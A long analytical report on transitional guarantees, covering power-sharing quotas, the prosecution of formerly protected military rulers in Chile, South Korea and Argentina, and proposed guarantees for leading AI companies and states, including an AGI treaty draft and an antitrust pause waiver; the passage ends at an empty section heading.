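Lijphart counted pre-war Lebanon as a consociational democracy, so the civil war was an awkward case for him. He blamed the war mostly on pressure from the regional conflict, but he also criticized the fixed six-to-five ratio, which couldn't adjust as the population changed. In later work he distinguished systems that name the groups in advance from those that let groups define themselves by winning votes, and he preferred the second.

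John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary developed this into a distinction between "corporate" and "liberal" power-sharing. A corporate formula assigns offices by ethnicity or religion, as in Lebanon and Bosnia, while a liberal one shares them among whichever parties win enough votes. Northern Ireland's formula is mostly liberal, dividing ministries by party strength. After voters moved toward the cross-community Alliance Party, it gained a second ministry in 2024 without anyone having to amend the formula. But Northern Ireland also keeps a corporate element, because on certain votes the assembly counts majorities of unionists and nationalists separately, and Alliance members belong to neither group.

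Donald Horowitz objects that guaranteed places give leaders no reason to seek votes outside their own group. He prefers electoral rules that make candidates depend partly on support from other communities. In *Sustainable Peace* (2005), Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild accept that power-sharing can help start a peace but argue that it endangers democracy if it continues, because leaders can use their guaranteed positions to demand more.

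Lebanon complicates Horowitz's remedy. Every voter in a Lebanese district votes for candidates of all the sects with seats there, so politicians already need votes from other communities, yet the parties have stayed largely sectarian. In a reply published online by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, Lebanon's Constitutional Council defends the quotas as having corrected old inequalities between communities. But the council's list of the main causes of that correction begins with public schools and a state university, which don't need reserved seats in parliament.

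The defenders are more convincing about ending wars. Bosnia has not returned to war since 1995, and it's hard to see which majority could have governed it then with the others' consent. Foreign troops deserve part of the credit for that peace, as Syria's army does for Lebanon's until 2005. But this defence supports sharing power much more than it supports a rule that Jakob Finci may not be president. McGarry and O'Leary's liberal version would have met most of the Strasbourg court's objections, though Serb and Croat leaders might not have signed it in 1995, because it would have protected them only as long as people kept voting for their parties.

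### Clauses that set a date or a review

Research on how power-sharing ends relies on comparing a handful of cases. Timothy Sisk and Christoph Stefes used South Africa to argue that sharing works best as an interim step. In Colombia, an older case, Liberals and Conservatives agreed after a decade of bloodshed to divide Congress and the cabinet equally and to alternate the presidency until 1974. The alternation and the equal division of Congress ended on time. But in 1968 the parties had extended cabinet parity to 1978, after which the president had to offer the second-largest party an "adequate and equitable" share of posts. That requirement had no end date, and coalition government lasted until the Conservatives went into opposition in 1986.

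Burundi's 2005 constitution, which followed a peace agreement between parties of the Hutu majority and the Tutsi minority, reserved 40% of seats in the lower house and half of the Senate for Tutsi, whom most estimates put at about 14% of the population. It also capped either group's share of the army at half. These quotas had no end date. Article 289 of the 2018 constitution gave the Senate five years to evaluate the quotas in government, parliament and the courts, and then to end or extend them. The Senate began its consultation in mid-2023, when the five years were up, and Burundians elected their next parliament under the quotas in June 2025.

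Article 289 of Burundi's constitution gives the review to the Senate but doesn't provide for the Senate failing to reach a decision. The ruling party, which has its roots in a Hutu rebel movement, controls the Senate. Half the senators are Tutsi, which offers some protection, but most of them owe their seats to the same party. Burundi's quota is more likely to end than Lebanon's, because the people who decide could probably do without it, while those who decide in Lebanon gain from theirs. But Burundi's quota may end before the minority is safe.

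Burundi's quotas, unlike Bosnia's, have made party politics less ethnically divided. No more than two of every three consecutive candidates on a party's list could come from the same ethnic group, so parties had to recruit both Hutu and Tutsi. Political conflict shifted largely from Hutu against Tutsi to the ruling party against its mainly Hutu rivals. The ruling party has become harshly authoritarian, so Burundi is hardly a model, but its experience suggests that how people organize politically depends on the particular rule they are given.

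### What happens if nobody acts

A drafter can test any interim clause by supposing that every politician does nothing until the date passes.

| Clause | If nobody acts |
|---|---|
| Lebanon: equal seats until parliament passes a new electoral law | The old rule continues |
| Bosnia: ethnic seats in the presidency and House of Peoples | The old rule continues |
| Bosnia: parliament may change how three foreign judges join the Constitutional Court after five years | The old rule continues |
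| Burundi: the Senate reviews the quotas within five years | Not stated, and the quotas have continued |
| Colombia: equal division of Congress until 1974 | The old rule lapsed |
| South Africa: cabinet seats until 30 April 1999 | The old rule lapsed |

In the first four cases, the people who want change have to assemble a majority and sometimes overcome a veto. An end date would shift that burden to the people who want to keep the formula, as it would have for the army's seats in Myanmar. If the Dayton drafters had let the ethnic test for the presidency expire after, say, four elections, any one of the three peoples could have blocked its renewal.

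The draft also needs a replacement rule that takes effect on the expiry date. If Lebanon's sectarian seats had expired without a new electoral law, members, who already postpone elections readily, would have had an excuse to do so again. The clause could have provided that, from the third post-war election, the candidates with the most votes in each district would win, whatever their sect. The people whose posts end on the expiry date must also be unable to change it. Lebanon's parliament can extend its own term with an ordinary vote, whereas South Africa's assembly was bound by principles it could not amend.

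Leaders who fear the expiry date may refuse to sign, or may threaten to break up the country as the date approaches. Letting parts of the formula expire at different times probably helps. In Bosnia, the rule on who may stand for the presidency could have lapsed first, allowing Finci to run, while the veto over vital interests stayed in place until a later date.

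## Prosecuting leaders who had been promised safety

Unlike the party leaders of Lebanon and Bosnia, a retired general depends on the army's new commanders, the judges and whoever wins the next election to defend his guarantee. In Chile, South Korea and Argentina, these people protected former military rulers for years and then allowed them to be prosecuted.

### Pinochet

Pinochet had three protections against prosecution in 1998. His government's 1978 amnesty covered crimes committed between the coup of September 1973 and March 1978, when most of the regime's killings took place. As a senator for life, he had immunity unless judges lifted it. He also had the army's support, though he had retired as its commander in March 1998. He had confined troops to barracks in 1990, and soldiers in combat dress had gathered near the presidential palace in 1993, in both cases partly because investigators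 were looking into army payments to his son.

None of this protected Pinochet in London, where police arrested him in a clinic on 16 October 1998 on a Spanish warrant. In *Regina v. Bow Street Metropolitan Stipendiary Magistrate and Others, Ex parte Pinochet* (1998), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three to two that he was not immune, as a former head of state, from extradition for torture and hostage-taking. Another panel set the ruling aside that December because one judge had not disclosed his links with Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. A new panel reheard the case in 1999 and denied him immunity for torture by six to one, a vote that *The Pinochet Case No. 3* (1999) calls impressive.

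Torture committed abroad had been a crime in British law only since September 1988, so the judges threw out most of the charges against Pinochet. According to Statewatch's *UK*, neither Britain nor Spain could try him after the ruling for the worst period, from 1973 to 1976. The home secretary, Jack Straw, decided he was too ill for trial and sent him home in March 2000.

Pinochet's arrest had more effect in Chile. The Chilean government had demanded his return on the ground that only Chilean courts should try him, so it could hardly object when they began to do so. *The Impact of Human Rights Trials in Latin America* (Sikkink and Walling 2007) describes a wider pattern in which amnesties lead victims to bring cases in foreign courts, which makes governments and suspects who dislike foreign trials more willing to accept trials at home.

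In August 2000 Chile's Supreme Court lifted Pinochet's immunity by 14 votes to 6. Judge Juan Guzmán charged him over the Caravan of Death, an army squad that had toured the country in 1973 executing prisoners. The courts ended that case in 2002 after finding that he had dementia, and he gave up his Senate seat. Other judges still brought further charges, but he died under house arrest in December 2006 without having been convicted.

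Chile's 1978 amnesty was still law, but Judge Guzmán got around it by arguing that a disappearance continues until someone finds the victim, an argument Garzón later tried in Spain. Chile's Supreme Court accepted Guzmán's argument in 1999. An officer could still claim the amnesty if his victim's body was found, so officers had a reason to say where the bodies were. In January 2001 the armed forces handed over information on about 200 victims, some of it false. After the Inter-American Court condemned the amnesty in 2006, Chilean judges stopped applying it to killings as well, though Congress never repealed it.

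### The prisoners of Punta Peuco

In 1995, Chile opened a separate prison, Punta Peuco, for agents of the dictatorship. Thirty years later, President Gabriel Boric decided to make it an ordinary prison, according to Prensa Latina's *Progressive Chilean politicians welcome end of privileges at prison* (2025). The Supreme Court's criminal chamber had also been lenient, cutting many sentences substantially because so much time had passed since the crimes. In November 2024, according to Chile's judiciary (Poder Judicial), the court received an international judgment requiring the state to review or annul such reductions.

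The political mood has since changed. In March 2026, days before José Antonio Kast, a defender of Pinochet, became president, the Senate voted 23 to 22 to approve the outline of a bill on alternative sentences for elderly and terminally ill convicts (Semanario Local, 2026). In September, Kast said he would consider pardons case by case. More than 100 requests were pending, most from people convicted of dictatorship-era crimes (El Mostrador, *Kast desliza la idea de indultos*, 2026).

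In October El Mostrador's *No eran sólo 56 casos de delitos sexuales* (2026) revealed that the government had granted three sentence reductions to two Punta Peuco inmates convicted of crimes that included torture and kidnapping. El Clarín de Chile's *Caso Rabat* (2026) reported that three convicts had been freed, perhaps by counting each reduction as a different person. The justice minister, Fernando Rabat, a former lawyer for Pinochet, said the law obliged him to grant the reductions. His ministry then suspended new ones, according to El Financiero's *Gobierno de Kast rebajó penas a presos por violaciones de derechos humanos*.

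The pardons have not come either, so the officers are again waiting for a politician to keep his word. By 8 October the government had received 182 requests from prisoners of all kinds and had decided only one, which it refused (La Prensa Austral's *182 condenados esperan el perdón del Presidente Kast* (2026)). A libertarian party that wants the officers released complained of Kast, "He committed himself, nobody forced him."

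### Chun and Roh

General Chun Doo Hwan took control of South Korea in 1979 and 1980, and by the official count, about 200 people died when the army crushed an uprising in Gwangju. Chun had no written guarantee of safety, but he was protected by his successor, Roh Tae-woo, a fellow general who had helped him seize power. Faced with enormous protests in June 1987, Roh agreed to a direct presidential election and won it with 37% of the vote because two opposition leaders, Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, split the opposition vote. Under Roh, Chun had to apologize publicly and spend two years at a Buddhist temple, but he was not prosecuted.

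Kim Young-sam merged his party with Roh's in 1990 and became president in 1993 as the combined party's candidate. Within weeks he dismissed the army chief and began removing members of a secret society of officers that Chun and Roh had led. He was slower to act against the two men themselves. In July 1995 prosecutors still declined to charge them, reasoning that courts could not judge a coup that had succeeded.

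Three months later an opposition legislator exposed a slush fund, and Roh admitted collecting about 500 billion won from businesses. Many Koreans suspected that some of it had paid for Kim's own campaign. Kim now called for a special law, which parliament passed in December. The law excluded Chun's and Roh's time in office from the time limits for prosecution. Five of the nine constitutional judges thought this unconstitutional if the limit had already expired, but striking down a law requires six votes.

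In August 1996 a court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to twenty-two and a half years for mutiny, treason and corruption. An appeals court reduced the sentences to life and seventeen years. Kim Young-sam pardoned both men in December 1997, about two years after their arrest. The new president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, whom a military court had sentenced to death under Chun, agreed to the pardons. Both men still owed fines of more than 200 billion won each.

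### Argentina's officers

Argentina's officers won their protection after leaving power. The defeated junta granted itself an amnesty in 1983, and the new Congress annulled it that December. In 1985 a court convicted five former junta members and sentenced two of them, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, to life in prison.

When prosecutions in Argentina reached serving officers, President Raúl Alfonsín tried to limit them. The Full Stop law of December 1986 gave courts sixty days to bring any new charges, and judges hurried to charge several hundred people. Officers mutinied at Easter 1987. In June Congress passed the Due Obedience law, which presumed that most of them had only followed orders. Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, pardoned the convicted commanders in 1990.

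These laws did not cover the theft of prisoners' babies, for which a judge had Videla arrested again in 1998. Congress annulled both laws in 2003, and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005. According to La Voz de San Justo's *A 50 años de la dictadura militar* (2026), the court had ruled in 2004 that no time limit applies to crimes against humanity, and it voided pardons in 2007.

Courts have convicted 1,245 people and acquitted 250 since trials resumed in 2006, according to the prosecutors' count for 16 June (Procuraduría de Crímenes contra la Humanidad, *Estado actual del proceso de juzgamiento de crímenes contra la humanidad*, 2026). The count lists another 1,261 suspects as dead, presumably before a verdict, so slightly more cases have ended in death than in conviction. Of the 519 people in detention, 440 were held at home. In November 2026 the Supreme Court approved a new protocol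 on house arrest that could benefit convicted officers, according to *Posible beneficio para represores* (Greco, 2026). H.I.J.O.S., an organization of victims' children, called it an agreement for impunity.

### Why the protection ran out

| | Protection | Last threat of force | What removed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Amnesty of 1978, life seat, army | 1993 | Arrest abroad in 1998, then judges' new reading of the amnesty | Pinochet died awaiting trial; many subordinates went to prison |
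| South Korea | A friendly successor, then time limits | 1987, when Chun called off a deployment | Special law of 1995 | Life and 17 years, pardoned in 1997 |
| Argentina | Laws of 1986–87, later pardons | 1990 | Congress in 2003, Supreme Court in 2005 | 1,245 convictions by June 2026 |

In each country the courts acted some years after the army stopped being a danger. Loyal troops put down Argentina's last mutiny within a day in December 1990, but Congress did not annul the amnesty laws until 2003. In the meantime judges retired, and voters elected politicians such as Argentina's Néstor Kirchner, who had held no national office when Congress passed the laws and had nothing to lose by attacking them. Skaar (2010) argues that judicial reform is the main reason Chile and Argentina tried their officers before Uruguay did.

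Kim Young-sam fits this account less well, because he had been Roh's partner and owed him the presidency. Public anger about corruption seems to have moved him more than Gwangju did. Pinochet's secret bank accounts had a similar effect in Chile. Supporters who could justify the killings as having saved the country presumably found the accounts harder to defend.

Huntington predicted that in new democracies justice "comes quickly or it does not come at all". Sikkink and Walling think he and other sceptics were wrong because they assumed the old elite would stay as strong as it was at the handover. Of the 19 Latin American countries in transition they studied, 16 passed an amnesty, and 15 of those held trials anyway.

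### Whether such promises should be kept

The usual argument for keeping promises of safety is that imprisoning generals who stepped down gives generals still in power one more reason to stay. Another is that the country owes something in return for what it gained. If a promise persuaded an army to give up power without a fight, some people are alive because of it, and the country can't return that benefit when it cancels the promise.

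People who favour breaking promises of safety argue that the old regime extracted them by threat, and that nobody has to honour a contract signed at gunpoint. But enemies sign nearly every peace agreement under threat of more fighting. If such threats cancelled agreements, nobody could end a war by making a promise.

A better objection is that the victims never agreed to the promise. An opposition leader can give up ministries his own party might have held, but he can hardly give up a widow's claim against the men who shot her husband. She may also have gained from the peaceful handover, though, and as in Uruguay, her claim to learn what happened seems stronger than any claim about how long an 85-year-old should spend in prison.

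It also matters whether anyone made a promise. Pinochet's government granted itself amnesty, and the Concertación had campaigned on ending it. Chun had no guarantee beyond a friend in office. Argentina's elected Congress legislated for its officers after they had given up power, in exchange for an end to mutinies and not for a transition. None of the three countries clearly broke a promise that had secured a transfer of power. Uruguay's law, which its drafters tied to the 1984 talks, comes closer to such a promise.

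A dictator watching from abroad will probably notice that an old general has been arrested, but not whether the arrest broke a guarantee. Trials in Argentina or Chile may therefore make rulers elsewhere distrust guarantees even where nobody broke one, and that distrust harms the people living under those rulers rather than people in the countries holding the trials.

### What trials did to democracy

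Snyder and Vinjamuri (2003), in *Trials and Errors*, warned that prosecution by universal standards risked causing more atrocities than it prevented, because it took too little account of political realities. They thought the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Central Africa had "utterly failed to deter subsequent abuses", and that amnesties worked better because powerful people would cooperate with them.

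Sikkink and Walling tested such claims using US human rights reports for 1979 to 2004. For each country in transition, they recorded the years in which courts pursued state agents for past abuses. They found that coups followed in only 3 of the 17 Latin American countries that held trials, and they attribute none of these coups to the trials. But this count leaves out failed coup attempts. Argentina's Easter mutiny did not topple the government, but it helped stop the trials for sixteen years.

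They also compared state violence in the five years before a country's first trial and the ten years after, on a five-point scale. It fell in 11 of 14 countries. Much of this decline must be due to democracy, since in places like Argentina the earlier years were largely under the dictatorship. The seven countries with the most years of trials improved by 0.9 points on average, and the other seven by 0.3. With so few countries, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in seven. El Salvador, with only four years of trials, improved almost as much as Argentina did with nineteen, but El Salvador's civil war had also ended. In Brazil, which held no trials, state violence rose by 0.9 points after the transition.

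The figures are good evidence against the prediction that trials would bring democracies down, but much weaker evidence that trials make governments less repressive. Armies that can stop a trial usually do, so the countries with many trials are mostly those where the military had already lost the power to prevent them. The disagreement with Snyder and Vinjamuri is therefore also smaller than it looks. Vinjamuri (2017) restates their warning as applying to states with powerful spoilers and weak institutions, a description that fits Argentina in 1987 much better than Argentina in 2006.

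Later studies cover more countries. Sikkink counted 100 transitions between 1980 and 2004, 48 of them followed by at least one prosecution, and found less torture, killing and political imprisonment in the countries that prosecuted (Good Authority's *Kathryn Sikkink in the New York Times*). In *The justice balance* (2010), Olsen, Payne and Reiter credit combinations of measures, such as trials with amnesties, rather than any single measure. In *Behind Bars and Bargains* (2019), Sikkink, Dancy and colleagues link prosecutions to better protection from physical abuse, and amnesties to stronger civil and political rights. Both results are consistent with granting an amnesty while the army is dangerous and holding trials after it has weakened, though neither study shows that the order matters.

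Krcmaric's finding that culpable leaders have rarely gone into exile since 1998 suggests that some rulers still in power take note of prosecutions elsewhere. *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015), by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, is the most direct test of how this affects transitions. Personal dictatorships became less likely to democratize when neighbouring countries prosecuted former officials. Military and party regimes did not, apparently because their members expected to keep some power after a transition. Trials therefore seem to discourage transitions mainly under rulers who already had the least reason to believe a guarantee.

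### What a negotiator can truthfully promise

An opposition leader can promise that her party won't propose prosecutions, and that a government she leads will defend the amnesty in court and resist extradition requests. She can't promise how judges will rule in fifteen years or what a magistrate in Madrid will do next month, so she should tell the ruler this and advise against travelling abroad.

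How much a temporary guarantee of safety is worth to a leader depends a good deal on his age. Pinochet was 74 when he left the presidency, so eight years of safety were a large part of the life he could expect to have left. Chun was 57 when he stepped down and 65 when he was convicted, and he lived to 90.

Promises to limit punishment are probably easier to keep than promises not to prosecute. A law could rule out the death penalty, allow house arrest after a certain age, and reduce the sentence of anyone who discloses where victims' bodies are. Victims' families would still get a judgment and perhaps remains to bury, so a later government would have less reason to undo the arrangement. Argentina and South Korea both ended up with roughly this arrangement without planning to. It would be better to settle such terms at the start and apply the age rule to every prisoner, since Chileans are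 now arguing over whether officers deserve leniency that other prisoners don't get.

A ruler who knows about these prosecutions may decide to stay in power. Even a promise of complete and permanent immunity might not persuade him to leave, because Pinochet was arrested in London in 1998 despite his immunity in Chile.

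## Guarantees for AI developers and leading states

People who want AI development to slow down, or its profits to reach more of the world, have a problem related to that of negotiating with departing generals. The leading AI companies and governments are not about to lose power, but they too need a reason to accept limits, because they can carry on without anyone's agreement. Researchers and executives have suggested offering them a protected share of profits or votes, relief from antitrust law, or control of a joint project for some years. None of these ideas has yet become a binding agreement.

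### Promises about profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and several other researchers proposed a "windfall clause", a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits it later makes. In their illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing until its yearly profits pass 0.1% of world output, now a little over $100 billion, and it owes half of any profits above 10% of world output. Signing would cost little, since most companies will never earn that much. The incumbent makes the promise, so the public has to decide whether to believe it. A company that did earn that much would be rich enough to fight the contract in court for years, or to lobby for a law cancelling it.

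*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes more protection for the companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do. Private corporations would keep developing it under a government's rules, investors in many countries would buy shares, and the state would try to reduce the risk of expropriation. One contributor to the discussion of the proposal accepts much higher taxes on the very rich, such as an extra ten percentage points on incomes above a trillion dollars, but regards rates close to 100% as confiscation.

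Owners would have to trust that promise for as long as they held the shares, and the government would be more tempted to break it as the company's profits grew. Foreign shareholders might help, because their governments would object to a seizure, but a state that thought AGI was decisive for its security would probably tolerate their objections.

### What Intelsat offered the United States

Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite network, is the best precedent for a leading state that accepted a smaller role in stages. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sets out the terms.

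In 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement on a communications satellite network with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network, estimated from telephone traffic, and the United States received 60.1%. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Other histories put the initial American share at 61%, which fits that minimum better. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

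The other members still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so they required support from at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days about a budget, a contract or a launch, the extra share required fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

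The United States could have built the network alone, since it had the technology and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed. But the Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and foreign governments had to allow ground stations on their territory. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they couldn't. They accepted poor terms in exchange for a commitment to renegotiate them, because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. American negotiators expected to make concessions later in return for early control, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

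Talks on the definitive agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the network, and took management away from COMSAT after a transition that ran until 1979.

The interim agreement set a target date of January 1970 for new terms but had no sunset clause, so the old terms would continue until new ones replaced them. Lebanon's interim formula has survived for decades in the same way. Intelsat's members did replace the old terms, three years late. One reason was that the agreement required the governing committee to report on the alternatives and the United States to convene the conference. A more important reason was probably that the other members' bargaining position improved as they learned to build satellites, so the United States gained a little less from delay each year.

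### A draft treaty for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty. The note calls itself a work in progress and says its specifics are almost certainly wrong, but it is unusually concrete about what each party would get.

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree not to train the most powerful models outside it without permission. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that joined later, companies and individuals could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", including those that didn't join but didn't train frontier models or attack members. Countries that broke these rules would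 lose access to AI-related trade.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | AGI draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Who runs the work | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, fully from 1979 | One or more AI companies under contract |
| When the terms end | When new terms take effect, with a target of 1970 | No fixed date | New terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |

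The Americans would gain help with costs, foreign talent and priority access to advanced chips. The chosen companies would get training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Forethought concedes that this would speed up AI development, but accepts it because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause at dangerous moments without losing its lead.

The companies that don't win the contract most resemble an outgoing elite in this plan. They would have to stop frontier training or ask permission to continue, and the draft offers them only the right to buy non-voting shares. They would presumably lobby hard against the plan.

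Those non-voting shares also affect how much power the United States would have. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody cast the votes attached to it, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds alone. The summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree, but the treaty text in the appendix omits this condition. The treaty text should include it, because it may be the only check the other founders have in a vote.

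The first of the deadline's two dates depends on when AGI arrives, which an expert committee may have to decide, whereas South Africa's negotiators chose a calendar date. The treaty text also sets no default outcome if the parties miss the deadline. Since amendments need two-thirds of the votes, the United States could block any new terms it disliked, and by then it might have little reason to accept any.

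### The nuclear powers' permanent exception

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives five countries a privilege with no end date. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire any. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, of good-faith negotiations towards disarmament, though the article sets no timetable. More than half a century later, the five still own nearly all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads.

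The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide after twenty-five years whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons obtained a set of disarmament principles and stronger reviews, but gave up the chance to bargain again when a fixed extension expired.

The non-nuclear members' threat to let the treaty expire was never very strong. If it had lapsed, their neighbours would have been free to build nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers would have kept theirs. Expiry would have ended every member's commitments, so it would have hurt the non-nuclear members at least as much as the nuclear powers. The nuclear powers can also veto any amendment.

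A treaty on AGI could easily repeat this mistake. If the whole agreement expired, the United States would still have the data centres on its territory, and probably the most capable models, while the other members would lose their votes. It would be safer to let only the extra American votes expire and to leave the ban on outside training in force. This is an inference from the nuclear case; neither of Forethought's papers proposes it.

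Courts have not helped to enforce Article VI. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and in 2016 the judges dismissed the cases against them without ruling on the merits.

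### The antitrust waiver

AI companies have asked for permission to talk to each other, a more modest request than a share of world government. American antitrust law usually forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. In June 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that the law might prevent one.

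Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the request explicit on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic committed to doing unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. For the second step, Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded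 favourably that day, though Altman added that the work need not wait for an exemption.

Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argued that the public exchange amounted to an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that this reduced the value of a subscription. They didn't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. They also cited a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The same statement could support Amodei's case, since it explains why a company might want its rivals to be bound too.

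The request has little support in Washington. Senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Amodei had called his waiver narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad one.

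Antitrust specialists were more skeptical of an exemption than of cooperation itself. Most of those quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statute but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would help, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a particular plan. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. In July, the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were already revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

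Guidance is a sensible tool for a regulator but a rather poor guarantee, because an agency can easily withdraw it. One of the Chamber's experts preferred it for that reason. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Only Congress could do that, and it has granted temporary antitrust protection before. In 2006 it let the government approve meetings among drug companies preparing for pandemics, with limited protection from antitrust law that was to expire after six years. Congress later extended it.

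On 29 September six of the companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself, and pace development at the frontier.

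### Who needs the promise

None of these proposals draws on the theory of democratic transitions, so applying Fearon and Francois's model to them is this report's own inference. The model fits poorly in one important respect. The army in the model wants a guarantee because leaving office will weaken it. A state or company that expects AI to make it stronger every year lacks that reason to seek a guarantee and can wait instead.

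The other countries then face the commitment problem, because they have to trust the leading one to keep sharing profits and votes when it no longer needs their chips or their consent. This is closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where the elite has to hand over the vote now because nobody trusts it to share later. So countries that join an AGI project should probably prefer small powers they can use from the first day to large ones that begin after AGI arrives.

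Among the members, the Netherlands and Japan are closer to the army's position than the United States is. Forethought notes that American developers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and chips from TSMC in Taiwan, though this could change if the United States built its own industry or had already bought enough chips. These suppliers can ask for a lot today, but perhaps much less in ten years. Like Myanmar's officers with their jade mines, they would want direct control of something the other side values.

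Forethought's draft would give all the founders' leaders switches that can shut down the project's data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the whole. But half of the computing capacity would be in the United States. A government planning to break the agreement could first post guards and disable the switches, or copy the weights while they were unlocked for use. Whether engineers can prevent this matters more than the voting percentages, and Forethought lists it as an open question.

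An alliance of this kind might also make it harder for outsiders to restrain it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* observes that a government can take over a company that grows too powerful, while only other countries' threats can restrain a government. If a consortium includes every country that makes essential equipment, fewer countries outside it can make a serious threat. Including the suppliers would make the agreement easier to reach, but the rest of the world would have less protection if the consortium misused its lead.

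A leading state might still want a deal if it expected to lose its lead, as the United States did in 1964. Forethought accepts that a growing American advantage would make the same deal less attractive. A government that can't tell whether it will be ahead or behind in five years also has some reason to accept rules that protect whoever is behind, but it will lose that reason once it knows.

AI companies have no coup value, because they can't seize the state, but they can lobby, sue, pay for election campaigns or move some of their work abroad. Moving is hard for a business that needs enormous data centres and chips subject to export controls. In Fearon and Francois's model, the winners leave the old elite only what it could get by fighting, which might not be much for an AI company facing a determined government.

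Companies have an advantage over generals because courts will usually enforce a contract with the government after the next election, whereas Chile's courts eventually found ways around Pinochet's amnesty. A ten-year purchase agreement or a fixed-term licence is therefore a fairly believable promise. The patent system has worked this way for centuries. An inventor publishes the invention in return for a monopoly, which now usually lasts twenty years from the application and then lapses without a vote. The risk is that the company will persuade the government to extend the term. In 1998, after lobbying by film studios among others, Congress added twenty years to copyright terms, including those of existing works.

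Britain has proposed an agreement among states that needs much less trust. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Britain will pursue this through its 2027 G20 presidency. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

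Those terms impose only duties and give the leading countries no protected position. This makes the compact fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty but gives those countries less reason to accept strict terms, though they may sign if the duties are light. Incident reporting could still be a useful first stage, because a government can test whether its rival reports honestly before it risks slowing down. The White House has already taken a small step of this kind with China, an incident hotline that Amodei welcomed.

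### Whether guarantees would entrench the leaders

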